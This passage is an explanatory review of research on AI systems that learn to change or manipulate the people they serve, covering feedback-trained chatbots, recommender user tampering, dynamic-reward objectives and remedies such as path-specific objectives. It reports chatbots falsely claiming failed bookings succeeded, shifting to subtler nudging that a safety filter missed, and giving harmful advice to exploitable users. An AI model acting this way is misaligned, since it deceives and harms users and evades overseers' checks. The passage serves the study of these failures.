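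One attempted remedy shows how blocking one kind of influence can encourage another. In a booking task, the booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had worked. The researchers then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started nudging users to give up the trip, which was harder for the filter to recognise. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the harmful advice, but the chatbot could still learn to give such advice from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

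Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these settings with 11 models, making half of the users gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others. In the therapy setting, this gap was smaller for larger models (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). The gap was larger for larger models when users asked a general assistant whether to try something harmful (0.81) or asked about politics (0.72).

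The researchers traced this reversal to details such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist and whether it described the user's weaknesses or left the model to infer them. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful.

The training methods also differed. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful reply could have a large effect if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what the model already tends to say. Safety training that makes harmful replies rare therefore protects better under the second method. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the trends with size may not extend to current models. Both experiments used language models to simulate the users' feedback.

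### Incentives to change users

Research on recommender systems had described the incentive to change users before these chatbot experiments. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) discuss a system scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it didn't exist, and warn that changing the training method can cause the system to start acting on it.

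Their simulation trains a population of recommenders and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. A recommender whose users have become more predictable is more likely to be copied. A company could create the same incentive by repeatedly refitting its model of users and keeping whichever versions of its system score best over time. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) later reused the simulation.

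*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) uses causal diagrams to define user tampering, in which a recommender raises its reward by changing its users. In a simple simulation of media recommendations, a standard learning algorithm learned to do this without being programmed to change preferences.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues put the problem in a more general form, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system's action changes the state of the world and earns a reward from a fixed function. Here the reward function R_θ depends on the person's cognitive state θ, which the system's actions can also change:

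(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) ~ T( · | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

where s is the state of the world, a is the action and T is the transition model. The same action can be good according to one θ and bad according to another, so the designer has to decide which version of the person should judge it.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his present preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. A system that adds up rewards as Bob experiences them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences, they prove that such a system will always cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the average reward afterwards is higher than any it could get without the change.

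A short planning horizon isn't a reliable remedy. It prevents influence that takes many steps, but it can also leave the later harms of influence out of the system's objective. Clickbait gets more clicks immediately but gradually makes people trust the feed less, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
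|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those they have at the end | Rewards winning them over by any means |
| Initial reward | Those they had at the start | Can hold them to old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have had under inaction | Gives up on helping them improve on their natural course |
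| Constrained real-time reward | Present ones, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set the designer considers correct | Requires a moral judgement about what people should want |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences they could come to have, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

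Training a recommender to maximise engagement resembles optimising the real-time objective. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles optimising the final objective, which may help to explain why chatbots flatter users.

The comparison already assumes that the designer knows exactly how people change, so a better transition model would not remove these weaknesses. Judging by baseline preferences can even lead a system to influence people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. Without the system, he would keep longing to be a poet and never try. A system that judges everything by those baseline preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, changing what he wants in the process.

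### Varied simulators and pessimistic penalties

Training with more varied simulated users makes it harder for a system to rely on the quirks of one. Besides the user study, Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with language models as judges. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the original 55% of the time. Giving the simulated users different personas, such as an impatient one, raised this to 61%, while fine-tuning the simulator on real messages raised it to 68%. A larger role-playing model made little difference, but a larger fine-tuned one raised the win rate to 75%. Making simulated users behave realistically seems to matter more than varying them with invented personas.

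A designer can also keep one simulator out of training and track the system's score with that simulator. In LOGIGEN, the score with GPT-4.1 would have shown when to stop training. The check weakens if the designer uses the same simulator to choose among many versions of the system, because the simulator's errors then affect the choice.

A stricter way to use several models is a pessimistic penalty, which is based on the largest induced change that any plausible model predicts. In the example at the start of this section, a model has about a 2.3% chance of underestimating a policy's influence by 0.10 or more, so about 23 of the 1,000 policies would look at least that much safer than they are. If the penalty used the largest of five predictions, a policy would look that much safer only if all five models underestimated its influence by at least 0.10. The chance of that is about six in a billion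 if the models' errors are independent. If all five models had the same errors, about 23 policies would still look that much safer than they are.

Models of people are unlikely to have independent errors. For example, five models that all leave out habit will all miss a change in a person's habits. Changing a simulator's temperature or persona varies how the simulated person talks, but may not vary how that person's beliefs respond to a message. Using several models therefore assumes that at least one of them represents each important kind of influence roughly correctly.

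### Removing the incentive

Another approach is to stop rewarding the system for the effects of its influence, so that training doesn't favor influencing people. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it wouldn't be rewarded later for changing its current users. When Farquhar and colleagues tested this method, it slowed the drift in users' preferences at first but led to more drift later, because the recommenders also became more accurate.

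Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective. They identify "delicate" variables, such as preferences, for which good outcomes are hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. An action can raise the reward directly, for example by showing people something they already like, or indirectly, by changing what they like. The objective calculates the reward as if the delicate variables had developed as they would after some default action, so the system gains no reward by changing them.

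Suppose feed A gets 5 clicks this week and changes users' tastes so that it gets 9 next week. Feed B gets 6 clicks each week and leaves tastes alone. An ordinary recommender chooses A, because it gets 14 clicks in total and B gets 12. A path-specific objective instead counts the clicks A would get next week from users with their default tastes. If that number is 5, A scores 10 and the recommender chooses B.

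The system can still respond to changes it didn't cause. In a toy problem, someone is blocking an agent's shortcut to an ice cream. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and takes the shortcut. An agent with the path-specific objective goes the long way round, but takes the shortcut if the person ends up in the river by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default. A designer can simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, use a simple rule for how they usually develop, or hold them at their present values. Simulating a trusted policy requires a transition model for the baseline, but not for the system's own influence. A wrong default makes the system serve people worse, but gives it no incentive to change them as long as the default doesn't depend on the system's actions. Refitting the baseline model on data the system has shaped would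 break this condition and bring the incentive back.

If the designer holds preferences at fixed values, the system doesn't need to forecast them. But if the designer never updates those values, the system will keep serving tastes that people may no longer have, and under the mere-exposure rule this would move their preferences back toward those tastes.

The objective protects only the variables the designer lists. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty to the service, because they thought it fair to earn loyalty with good recommendations. If loyalty included a compulsive habit, the system would still have an incentive to strengthen that habit.

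The designer must also work out what reward an action would have earned if people's tastes had been different. Experiments can't identify this without further assumptions, except for effects within a single step. The designer can build those assumptions into a simulation but can't easily check them in people.

Finally, the approach assumes that influence does little harm when nothing rewards it, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Their simulation lacked this property because users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions of the objective slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but they didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, which strengthens those tastes even if nothing rewards it for doing so. A penalty could limit this remaining drift,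 but calculating it would again require forecasting how the system changes its users.
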